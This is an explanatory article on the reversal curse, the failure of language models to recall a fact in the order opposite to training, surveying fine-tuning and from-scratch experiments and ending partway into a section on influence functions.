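# The reversal curse: why language models store facts in one direction

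## What the reversal curse is and how a language model learns a fact

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one it was trained on. In the standard example, from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" but could not answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) published the example and named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They suspected that it happened because many pages in the training text start from Tom Cruise and go on to his mother, while few start from his mother.

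Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, notes that newer models can likely answer the question about the son, and hints that this is because the study dates from 2023. That is plausible, since articles about the reversal curse have put the two names on the web in both orders. A February 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still lists the reversal curse and illustrates it with the same mother and son.

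A forward fact is a fact stated in the same order as in the training data. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is a forward fact whose first entity, A, is Tom Cruise and whose second, B, is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A reverse query is a prompt that gives B and requires A as the answer. Each entity keeps its letter, so Tom Cruise is still A in the reverse query.

Wrong answers alone make a loose test, because a model can lean towards the right name and still output another. Berglund and colleagues therefore added a stricter criterion. They compared the probability that the model assigns to the correct name, given the description, with the probability it assigns to a name picked at random. The curse holds in the strict sense when

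p(A | reverse query) is no higher than p(random name | reverse query).

A model that meets this condition shows no trace of the fact in its output when the prompt starts from B. Berglund and colleagues noted that the model could in principle have made the inference without printing it, because language models learn to predict what people write, which is not always what is true. They preferred to describe the curse as a failure to learn a regularity in text. People vary the order of their sentences, so a corpus that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to contain "B is A" as well, and a good learner would raise its probability for the second sentence after training on the first.

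### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most large models learn by next-token prediction. At every position in a training text the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, using only the tokens to the left, and training pushes up the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

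L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms), and a token to which it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula is based on a factorization, which splits the probability of a whole text into a product of conditional probabilities. This factorization runs left to right, but probability theory equally allows right-to-left or any other order.

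Now take the sentence "A is B" and pretend that each entity is a single token. The loss has three terms:

L = − log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

The model learns the fact by lowering the last term, which raises the probability of B after A. A reverse query such as "B is …" depends on p(A | B is), which is not in the sum. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this the core of their hypothesis in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*: when A consistently comes before B in the data, training raises p(B | A) but does not guarantee anything about p(A | B).

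The forward sentence "A is B" trains both p(A) and p(B | A), the factors in the numerator of Bayes' rule, p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B). An experimenter could therefore use the rule to find A from B, by having the model score "A is B" for every candidate A and picking the one with the highest score. But a model completing "B is …" doesn't run this search. It computes the next token directly from the preceding tokens, and the forward sentence gave it no training signal for this string.

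### What a training step changes

The network design behind nearly all of these models is the transformer. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts:

- **Attention** moves information between positions. Each position produces a query vector, compares it with the key vectors of other positions, and takes in a weighted average of their value vectors, with the largest weights where query and key match best. In a next-token model a causal mask blocks everything to the right, since the model could otherwise copy the token it has to predict.
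- **The MLP layer** (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) transforms the vector at each position separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Researchers often describe the MLP layers as the place where a language model stores facts, usually as key-value pairs. A pattern in the incoming vector acts as a key, and the layer adds a particular output vector, the value. The pattern for "Tom Cruise's mother" would trigger an output that favours "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". (Attention also has keys and values, but they are different objects.) On this account, each entry has a direction, from key to value. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, by Berglund, Tong and colleagues,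 found the curse unsurprising for this reason, since a lookup table that maps input A to output B is a different mechanism from one that maps B to A. Berglund and colleagues treated the earlier work on directed storage as only circumstantial evidence.

A language model learns facts through gradient steps. For each weight, training calculates how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, then moves it a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight with no influence on the loss stays where it is. When the model predicts B in "A is B", the input contains A but not B, so the step may change the representation of A to carry information about B. As Berglund and colleagues remark, it would make sense to change the representation of B too, but the step depends on predicting B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models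 Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simplified one-layer transformer, the weight linking input B to output A receives a gradient of exactly zero. Real text usually continues after B, so B does become input, but the model then learns to predict what follows it.

Next-token prediction has an older rival in masked training, which hides some tokens of a text and trains the model to restore them from the visible tokens on both sides. BERT, a widely used model of 2018, learned this way. The loss has the same form as before, with a different condition behind the bar:

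L = − Σ log p(xₜ | all visible tokens), summed over the hidden positions t

If the procedure hides A, the training example becomes "___ is B", and the model has to predict A from B. Masked diffusion models extend this method by hiding a varying share of the tokens, sometimes all of them, and they generate text by filling in the blanks step by step. Jeon and colleagues argue that masking does not remove the curse by definition, because "___ is B" and "B is ___" place the blank on different sides of B, so success on one does not by itself explain success on the other.

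### Which facts can be reversed

The shorthand "A is B" covers several kinds of fact, and a reverse query is a fairer test of some than of others. We can write a stored fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Tom Cruise / mother / Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

The clearest case is a statement of identity. Berglund and colleagues invented the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" for their experiments. It pairs a name with a description that fits only one person. If A is identical with B, then B is identical with A, so the reverse query has exactly one correct answer. Lv and colleagues require the relation to be one-to-one, meaning that every name corresponds to one description and every description to one name. The word "is" does not guarantee this. "A whale is a mammal" has the same grammar, but "A mammal is a whale" is false. Jeon and colleagues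 call this kind of mistake over-reversal, and a model that avoids it is behaving correctly.

Most relations have an inverse with a different name. The inverse of "mother" is "son" or "daughter", and the inverse of "written by" is "wrote". Reversing such a fact means changing the relation as well as swapping the two names, so a model could fail simply because training never connected the two relation words. To guard against this, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, show the model most facts in both directions and hold back the reverse of only some. The model then sees many examples of how the relation reverses, so if it still fails on the held-out facts, not knowing the inverse is an unlikely explanation.

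Reversing a fact is awkward when the relation is many-to-one, meaning that many subjects share one object. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, use the sentence "*The Trial* is written by Kafka". The reverse query "Kafka has written ___" has several correct completions, including *The Metamorphosis* and *The Castle*, so a model that gives one of those has made no error. The relation "developed" is one-to-many, since Apple developed many products but "the iPhone is developed by ___" has a single answer. The relation between actors and films is many-to-many. Xu and colleagues ask open questions only where the reversed relation has a unique answer, and use yes-or-no questions for the rest.

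The famous example does not fully meet this standard, because siblings share a mother, which makes the child-to-mother relation many-to-one. A model asked to name a mother's child could correctly name the celebrity's brother or sister, so Berglund and colleagues asked each of these questions ten times. A wrong answer about a real family is weaker evidence than a wrong answer about an invented director, whose description fits nobody else.

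### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The curse is puzzling because the same models can usually reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, which is called in-context knowledge. Knowledge in the weights is what a model retains from training. The model has to rely on it in free recall, when the prompt contains neither the source text nor a list of candidate answers. Berglund and colleagues put their invented statements into the prompts of GPT-3 models of four sizes, along with three solved examples, and asked for each fact in the opposite order. Accuracy was 96.67% in one condition and 100% in all the others. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the comparison with the whole training set in the prompt. Models then reversed the facts almost perfectly, while fine-tuning (further training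 of an existing model) on the same sentences left reversal accuracy near zero.

The architecture helps explain the difference. If a prompt says "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asks who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, both names are already in the context when the model answers. Attention can match the title in the question with the title in the statement and retrieve the name near it, so the weights don't need to link the title to the composer beforehand. But the result still rules out one simple explanation, that these models cannot work out what "composer of" implies in the other direction.

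*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that small models, about the size of GPT-2, can make reversal errors even when the fact is in the prompt. After "The son of Michael is John", such a model may prefer a wrong name to complete "The father of John is". The three solved examples in the GPT-3 prompts may have helped the smallest model in that test. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues found that models could reverse some facts learned through fine-tuning, at a rate above chance, when those facts were connected to many related statements. For example, training on "birds include eagles" may support "eagles are a type of bird" if other sentences mention that eagles have wings.

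The distinction also determines whether a home-made test is valid. *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* advises asking for the celebrity's parent first, then asking for the parent's child in a separate dialog that doesn't contain the child's name. In a single chat, the first exchange stays in the prompt, and the model can use it to answer the second question. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that GPT-4 connected mother and son once both names had appeared in the same window.

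Researchers have looked for the cause by teaching models invented facts, training small models from scratch, questioning large pretrained ones about real people and memorised texts, and proving theorems about gradient descent. They have also edited weights, changed the training objective and the training data, compared a model's internal representations of a fact stated in each order, and tested deleted facts in both directions to see whether they were gone.

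## Fine-tuning experiments on invented facts

The question about Tom Cruise's mother cannot establish the reversal curse by itself, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put her name before his. For this reason, Berglund and colleagues called the conclusions from their test on celebrities and their parents tentative, and based their main claim on invented facts. A model's earlier training text cannot include facts about invented people, so the experimenter decides which part of each fact comes first.

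### Experiment 1: celebrities who do not exist

The researchers had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions, each description meant to fit only one person, and divided the pairs at random into three subsets of 30 facts. In the NameToDescription subset the name comes first, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington and her film. In DescriptionToName the description comes first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third subset, Both, states each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers used it only for training, to show the model that such facts can be stated in either order.

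Each sentence had 30 paraphrases, all of which kept the original order of name and description. The two one-way subsets therefore contained 900 sentences each, and the Both subset contained 1,800. Each of the 3,600 sentences was a separate training document, which was useful since a longer document might have repeated the name after the description and so revealed the reverse order.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on this material and then tested each fact with 10 held-out prompts, which are wordings that did not occur in training. Some were questions and others were unfinished sentences. The model gave its most probable output each time, and an answer counted only if it matched exactly. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

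| The prompt gives | The model must supply | Accuracy if training put the name first | Accuracy if training put the description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| the name | the description | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| the description | the name | 0.0% | 96.7% |

Both figures in the bottom row come from questions that give a description and ask who it is. The model named the right person almost every time for the description-first facts and never for the name-first facts. Because the facts were assigned to the subsets at random, the order of the training sentences is the only systematic difference between them. A description therefore works as a cue if it came first in the text, while a name fails as a cue if it came second. This rules out the explanations that invented names are hard to produce or that models store facts under people's names.

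The model scored 50.0% on name-first facts, where exact matching is a stricter test because the answer is a description rather than a name. Incomplete learning can't explain the reversal failure, because the model recalled description-first facts with 96.7% accuracy in the trained order but only 0.1% in reverse.

### The probability of the correct name

A model that scores zero may still have partly learned the association. If training had raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington", given her film, from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model could still have answered with another name every time.

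Berglund and colleagues therefore applied their stricter criterion, which compares the correct name with a random one. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they put the description into 10 held-out prompts, averaged the log-probability of the correct name, and did the same for a wrong name picked at random. They then compared the 30 correct values with the 30 random ones using a paired t-test, which tests for a difference in the means, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests for any difference between the two distributions.

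The researchers compared the log-probabilities of correct and random names in 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They found no significant difference in any model, and the smallest p-value among the 24 tests was 0.07. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct names and −10.28 for the random ones, or probabilities of roughly one in 35,000 and one in 29,000.

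The description had no detectable effect on the probability of the correct name. This matters more than the zero accuracy because if the correct name had become more likely without ranking first, more training or repeated sampling might have produced it. The weights may still hold some link between the name and the description, and Lin, Fu and colleagues looked for one in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* by turning the same dataset into multiple-choice tests.

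In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one, whereas learning would have made it more probable. One possible reason is that the random names may have included some from the other two subsets, where the model was trained to produce names after descriptions (the paper describes them only as names from the fine-tuning set). If so, the comparison slightly favoured the random names, and with 30 facts per run it could have missed a small gain, though not one large enough to matter in practice.

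### Attempts to make the models generalise

"Nothing helps", Berglund and colleagues wrote of their efforts to avoid the failure. Besides the paraphrases and the Both subset, which were part of the basic design, they tried these changes:

- They varied the model. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero for all four sizes of GPT-3 and for Llama-7b, a model from Meta's first Llama family.
- They varied the training settings, with 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-7b. None of them helped.
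- They enlarged the dataset to 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases per sentence, 40,000 documents in all. A single run of the smallest GPT-3 reached 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% on both subsets in reverse.
- They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and learns a few input vectors to put in front of the prompt. Llama-7b trained in this way on 30 versions of the Daphne Barrington fact. Its loss on the reversed sentence was about the same whether the prompt held her description or somebody else's.

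Experiment 3, which followed the celebrity test of Experiment 2, trained the model on instructions for answering questions, such as answering "What was your favorite book as a child?" with *Charlotte's Web*. The instructions in one dataset gave the question before the answer, while those in the other gave the answer first. Each dataset had 1,100 question-answer pairs, and for 1,000 of them training also included a worked example in which the answer followed the question. The test gave the model the questions from the remaining 100 pairs and checked whether it produced the prescribed answers.

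Llama-1 models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question first and below 7% when they had put the answer first. Even the few correct answers in the second case were probably guesses rather than reversals, since a question about a favourite book calls for a title, and a model that picks among the titles from its training will sometimes be right. The answer-first dataset included 1,000 demonstrations that an instruction in one order goes with an example in the other, but these did not help the models with pairs that lacked a demonstration. This is stronger evidence than the result from the Both subset of Experiment 1, which had only 30 facts stated in both orders.

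In the in-context control in the paper's appendix, the same four sizes of GPT-3 reversed nearly every celebrity fact when it was included in the prompt, so it is unlikely that the questions were simply too hard.

Berglund and colleagues acknowledged that a negative result of this kind depends on what the researchers thought to try. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on a reversal task from near zero to about 50% by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, none of which reverses a fact.

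### Replications on newer models

The dataset is public, and several groups have run it on models newer than GPT-3 and Llama-1. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) tested models including Llama-2 7B and reports 0% accuracy on name-first facts in reverse after standard fine-tuning. The scoring was lenient, since a name counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 64 tokens of the output.

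Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed replication in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on open questions that Lin and colleagues had written for the same facts. They scored each answer by the share of words in the true answer that it contained, which gives partial credit. With paraphrases in the training data, the models scored 0.91 to 0.99 in the trained order and 0.00 to 0.07 in reverse. Some of that 0.07 is noise from the scoring, since Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.067 on reversed name-first facts before it had seen any of them and 0.040 afterwards.

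Pan and colleagues also trained the models without paraphrases. Llama-3.1-8B then scored only 0.37 on name-first facts and 0.02 on description-first facts when tested in the trained order. Adding paraphrases raised both scores above 0.9 but left the reverse scores close to zero. Seeing a fact in many wordings therefore helped the model answer new questions about it, but only when the question gave the part that came first in training.

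Google DeepMind's Gemini models gave the same result, though the first test had a flaw. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash and had it score four names for each description, one of them correct. Accuracy was near zero, although a model that merely lacked the reversed fact should have matched the 25% expected from guessing. The model always preferred names it had seen as targets in training, whatever the description, and the names in the test set had appeared only at the beginning of sentences. The near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards certain names as well as a missing association.

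*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) addressed this problem by fine-tuning the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on 120 invented celebrities. The training data included 120 added examples that asked for a random name from the list with no description attached, so that the model practised producing all the names. The model still failed at the reversals, and allowing it up to 16 attempts per question brought no improvement. Sixteen random guesses among 120 names would include the right one about one time in eight, so the lack of improvement suggests that the model kept choosing from a narrow set of wrong answers.

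The same researchers then trained the model to reason at length before it answered, which helped somewhat. In a published example, the model is asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It goes through the names it can recall, recalls each one's description, and rejects those that don't fit. Each step uses a fact in the trained order. This roughly follows the search that Bayes' rule suggests, and it works only if the right name comes up as a candidate and the model recalls its description correctly. Accuracy on a single attempt remained low, well below the model's accuracy with the facts in its prompt.

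Coda-Forno and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model, which also scored near 0% on the celebrity dataset after next-token training. The result has held on every newer model that learned the facts in one order by ordinary next-token training, whether measured by exact matching, word overlap or repeated sampling. It did not hold for LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which scored between 0.79 and 0.99 in reverse after Pan and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same dataset. Chaudhry co-wrote three of the studies, so they are not all independent, but Pan and colleagues worked separately and reached the same conclusion. None of these groups fine-tuned any of the largest models of 2026.

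### Limits of the design

The training data contains only one fact about each invented celebrity, so a model can get from the film to Daphne Barrington's name only by reversing that fact. This makes the test clean but unusual, because facts in ordinary text are connected to other facts. Chaudhry and colleagues separated the two cases with a second dataset about invented categories. A strict reversal can be answered only by reversing a fact, while a non-strict one can be answered by combining other facts. The model that had learned to reason did well on the non-strict reversals and much worse on the strict ones. This probably also explains why Lampinen and colleagues found above-chance reversals among densely connected facts, since the model may have combined other facts to reach the answers.

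Realistic text narrows the gap too. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the same four Llama and Qwen models on 94 Wikipedia articles about events of 2025, with paraphrases that kept each article's order of information. The models scored 0.62 to 0.71 on questions that followed this order and 0.33 to 0.42 on questions that reversed it. Reverse scores were 0.13 to 0.24 before training, so the models learned something usable in that direction. On 100 invented biographies, the same models scored above 0.95 in the trained order and no more than 0.003 in reverse. Real articles may state a fact more than once and in different orders, and some of their answers are easier to guess than an invented name.

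The more serious limit is that all of these experiments used fine-tuning. A model already trained on a large part of the web might learn facts less deeply from a few thousand added sentences than it would if the same facts had appeared throughout its original training. Berglund and colleagues chose fine-tuning because pretraining was too expensive. Repeating their design cannot settle the question, which requires models trained from scratch on text in which the experimenter controls the order of every fact.

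## Models trained from scratch on synthetic facts

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so everything it learns comes from text that the experimenter chose or generated. This makes its right and wrong answers easier to interpret. A web-trained model that answers a reverse query correctly may have read the fact in that order, and one that fails may never have learned the fact or may not understand the question. With synthetic text, the experimenter can check whether the training set states the fact in the reverse order, and can test whether the model learned the fact and understands the question.

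### Naming a person from a biography

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the reversal curse independently of Berglund and colleagues in the same month, using models trained only on invented biographies. In their task, which they call inverse knowledge search, the prompt gives a person's attributes and the model has to name the person.

The biographies were created for another *Physics of Language Models* paper (2023) and describe 100,000 people in six sentences each. The sentences give a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. One biography starts with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and goes on to her childhood in Princeton, her degree in Communications from MIT and her job at Meta. A program draws the names and attributes independently at random, except that the employer determines the employer's city. It picks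 the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. The person's name always comes first, so the forward direction is always from name to attribute.

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote ten kinds of reverse query. The easiest gives all six attributes and asks only for the first name, while the hardest gives a birth date and asks for the full name. A birth date alone is often ambiguous. There are only 67,200 possible dates for 100,000 people, so even a perfect search by date would find the intended person only about half the time. But a date and a city together almost always identify one person, so ambiguity cannot explain a score near zero.

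Most of the models had the size and design of GPT-2 Small, with an updated way of encoding positions. Half of the people served as training examples for the reverse queries, which taught the models what such a question looks like and what kind of answer it needs. The test used the other half, whose biographies the models had read but whose reverse queries they had not. Allen-Zhu and Li tried two schedules:

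- **Fine-tuning afterwards.** The model first trains on all the biographies and then on the questions. The second stage uses LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone.
- **Mixed training.** The model trains on biographies and questions together from the start, and all its weights can change.

The biographies also came in 16 versions, because varied wording helps a model answer questions about a fact. Some versions give each person up to five differently worded biographies, some shuffle the sentences, and some replace pronouns with the person's full name. After fine-tuning, a model trained on one biography per person correctly answered 9.7% of forward questions, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the figure was 96.6%.

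Accuracy on reverse queries was near zero in all 16 versions and under both schedules, even when the models were given every attribute and had to supply only a first name. Results were almost identical for models about 5.5 times larger, trained on data about up to five million people with practically unlimited rewordings. The main objection to the fine-tuning experiments does not apply here, because these facts were present from the start of training and the best models could recall nearly all of them in the forward direction.

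Eight of the 16 versions repeat the full name in every sentence, but they still did not work. The repetition usually does give the model practice at predicting "Anya Briar Forger" after "October 2, 1996". However, the name has already appeared in the first sentence, and attention can copy it from there, so the model can probably predict all the later mentions without linking the date to the name in its weights.

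Allen-Zhu and Li made four more datasets, which showed that accuracy improved only when attributes came before the first mention of the name. In one, the biography opens with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gives the name in the second sentence. In another, the name comes in the third sentence. In the remaining two, it comes at the very end, with the other sentences in fixed or shuffled order. The researchers point out that this no longer counts as inverse search, because a question that gives the attributes follows the order of the training text. It is still a useful control, since it shows that these networks can find a name from a set of attributes if the training text gives the attributes first.

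### Why reverse questions about other people do not help

In their slides for *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li call reverse fine-tuning data "useless". Forward questions about half of the people do help with the other half, because the biographies have already taught the model to recall each person's birth city from their name, but not the reverse. The model only has to learn that a certain kind of question calls for the city.

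By training on a reverse question about Anya, the model can easily learn to recall her name from her attributes. But the program chose her name at random, so learning it doesn't help the model name anyone else. For a person in the test half, the model has learned the form of the question but still can't recall the name from the attributes.

With a single biography per person, mixed training raised accuracy on forward questions from 9.7% to over 85%, presumably because the questions influenced how the model stored the biographies. It did not improve accuracy on reverse queries. LoRA's limited capacity can't explain this failure, since mixed training can change every weight.

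The order of facts within the biographies also mattered. In the unshuffled versions, the employer always comes before the employer's city. The *Physics of Language Models* slides report that a model asked for both answered correctly 98% of the time if it had to give the employer first, and 5% of the time if it had to give the city first. This is probably because the employer had already appeared whenever the model had to predict the city during training. The employer determines the city, so the model could predict the city without learning a link to it from the person. With sufficiently varied and shuffled biographies, the model could answer in either order. The reversal curse may therefore be one case of a broader pattern in which a model links each item to whatever earlier text best predicted it.

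Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot do inverse search, "period", and blame left-to-right training. Their results support the first claim for isolated facts and for models with up to several hundred million parameters. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only as an illustration, because they could not check those models' training text. Their explanation goes beyond what they tested, since they varied the data, architecture and training schedule but did not compare other training objectives on reverse queries. They argued that a masked model like BERT would not help because it struggles even with forward questions, but later experiments on a simpler dataset gave a different result.

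### Simple Reversals

Allen-Zhu and Li taught reversal through questions. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) put the reversed statements directly into the training text and left out only 1% of them.

The Simple Reversals dataset has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its own inverse. For example, "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". Each entity has one partner for each relation, which makes 20,000 forward facts and 20,000 reversed ones. The training data contains all the forward facts and 19,800 of the reversed facts, and the other 200 are used for testing. Each sentence occurs several times with random tokens before and after it. In one-eighth of the training examples, both directions of a fact appear side by side, but this never happens for the 200 test facts.

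The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on this text by next-token prediction, in four runs. The model recalled the forward versions of the 200 facts, and it could reverse a fact when the forward statement was in the prompt. Without the statement in the prompt, its accuracy on the held-out reversals was close to zero. A much larger batch size, which exposed the model to many more training tokens, made no notable difference.

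Coda-Forno and colleagues reused the dataset and also found accuracy near 0% after next-token training. A masked model trained on the same facts answered 100% of the held-out reversals correctly, so the training text contains enough information to determine the answers.

The model does learn the rule from the 19,800 examples in one sense, because it can apply the rule when the forward statement is in the prompt. It fails when it saw the statement only in training. Lampinen and colleagues explain this gap with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". If the prompt contains this sentence, a model can answer both "Who did Plato teach?" and "Who taught Aristotle?" If the sentence occurred only in training, the model can answer only the first question. To answer the second, it would have to recall the sentence about Plato when the prompt mentions only Aristotle, which next-token training on the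 forward sentence never teaches it to do.

Training on the other 19,800 pairs also doesn't teach the model to store the reverse of a new fact while reading the forward version. When "fep are meeker than dax" appears in its own training example, the model can lower its loss by storing the sentence as a separate fact that leads from fep to dax. Working it out from the forward sentence would lower the loss no further. When both directions appear in the same example, the model can copy "dax" from the context. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the model wouldn't learn to store the reverse even if it predicted that a reverse question would follow, because training adjusts the weights to fit the text that actually comes next.

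They see the reversal curse as a failure of latent learning, a psychology term for learning information that has no use in the current task but may be useful later. In the classic experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran past food and water in a maze, then went straight to what they needed when they were later hungry or thirsty. Models fail in a similar way on another of their datasets, which involves no reversal. It contains 4,096 codebooks, each of which maps 40 input symbols to output symbols. The model trains on the full list for each codebook and on messages encoded with it, but for some codebooks certain symbols never occur in the messages.

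After training, the model could recite the unused entries, but it could use them to encode messages only if the list was in the prompt. The input symbol comes before the output symbol both in the list and in an encoded message, so word order can't fully explain this failure. A model's ability to use a fact stored in its weights seems to depend on the form in which it learned to use that fact, and reversing the order is one way to change the form. Both failures largely disappeared when the researchers put the relevant training document back into the prompt, which is relevant to whether a reversed fact is absent or only hard to recall.

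### Whether the reverse direction is harder to learn

Transformers might also recall facts poorly in reverse because they learn that direction less efficiently, even when the training data includes it. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) tested this with random strings, which have no grammar or meaning that could favour one direction.

Each string has eight characters, drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits. The dataset contains 40,000 pairs of an A string and a B string. Every A occurs once, but K different A strings share each B, where K is 1, 5 or 8. Going from A to B, there is always one correct answer. Going from B to A, there are K equally likely answers, so even a perfect predictor remains uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

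H(B | A) = 0 and H(A | B) = log K

With natural logarithms, the second value is 0 for K = 1, about 1.61 for K = 5 and about 2.08 for K = 8. No model's expected loss can fall below this floor. Sahasrabudhe therefore subtracts the floor from the training loss and calls the remainder the excess loss. The directional gap is the excess loss from B to A minus the excess loss from A to B.

He trained GPT-2 Small from random weights on each direction. For comparison, he trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which takes in the whole input string at once and has no causal mask. The excess losses were:

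| K | Transformer, A to B | Transformer, B to A | Gap in the transformer | Gap in the perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Sahasrabudhe attributes the transformer's larger gap to its causal architecture and the way it trains, but the gap may arise mainly because the forward task gets easier when its answers repeat. Adding the floor back gives the transformer's actual loss from B to A, which hardly changes across the three values of K (3.60, 3.68 and 3.65). The loss from A to B falls as the number of different B strings drops from 40,000 to 8,000 and then to 5,000. Subtracting log K corrects for the uncertainty about which A is wanted, but not for having to memorise five or eight times as many answers from B to A as from A to B.

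The perceptron had the same imbalance but a smaller gap than the transformer, which is some evidence for Sahasrabudhe's view. But the perceptron trained for 50 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001, while the transformer trained for 20 passes at 0.0001. By the end, the perceptron had learned far more of the one-to-one pairs, with an excess loss of about 0.5 compared with the transformer's 3.60. The two networks were at different stages of learning, so their gaps are hard to compare.

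When the transformer started from GPT-2's pretrained weights, the gap was only 0.06 for K = 5, and for K = 8 the excess loss was lower in the reverse direction (0.99) than in the forward direction (1.17). These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that pretraining does not eliminate the gap.

Whatever its cause, this gap is a different phenomenon from the reversal curse. Sahasrabudhe asks whether one direction is harder to learn when the model trains on it, so he holds out no pairs for testing. The reversal curse concerns what training in one direction teaches a model about the other. With one-to-one pairs, the transformer learned both directions equally well, but that doesn't show whether learning one would have taught it anything about the other. In Simple Reversals, learning one direction taught the model almost nothing about the other. Sahasrabudhe warns against using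 his benchmark to explain reversal failures in natural language.

### Isolated facts and natural text

The facts in the biographies and in Simple Reversals are deliberately unrelated to one another. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of the biographies for this reason. Since no fact follows from any other, a model can answer correctly only by recalling the fact, not by reasoning. The paper also cites earlier work showing that small models trained on such data store and use knowledge much as large ones do. That similarity is the main reason to expect the results to carry over to larger models, but the studies of synthetic facts did not test models close to the size of today's leading ones.

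Related facts, which are common in natural text, sometimes helped fine-tuned models infer a reversed fact. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether they also help models trained from scratch. They invented a world of 1,100 entities, arranged in categories and described in 11,000 documents closer to natural text, and gave the models multiple-choice questions with 64 options. In one version, similar entities had similar properties, so the models could use this similarity to help find the right answer. Ordinary next-token models did fairly well on held-out reversals in this version. In the other version, the wrong options came from the same branch of the category tree as the right one, so general similarity helped less, and accuracy fell.

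A web-trained model may therefore use associations of this kind to answer a reverse question correctly, even if it never learned the fact in reverse. Connected facts may also change what a model learns. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that some models trained from scratch on synthetic family trees can recover relations withheld from training.

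Experiments on synthetic data also cannot show how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers choose the order in which facts appear. Allen-Zhu and Li began every biography with the name, and Lampinen and colleagues chose which 200 reversals to leave out. On the web, a famous person's name may come before a description on one page and after it on another, while an obscure person's name and description may appear in only one order. The experiments predict near-zero reverse recall for an isolated fact that always appears in the same order, but the share of such facts has to be measured in a real corpus.

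## Evidence from models trained on ordinary text

Researchers have looked for the reversal curse in models trained on web text by estimating what a pretrained model learns from a single sentence and by asking deployed models about real people in both directions.

### Influence functions

An influence function uses the gradients of a trained model to estimate how much one training example changes the probability of a given output. Measuring this directly would require training the model twice, with and without the example, which would take far too much compute for a large model.

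Suppose the output is "George Washington" after the prompt "The first President of the United States was", and the training example is some sentence z. One gradient gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make "George Washington" more likely. Another gives the direction in which training on z would move them. If these directions agree, z raises the probability of the name. The formula is

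I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

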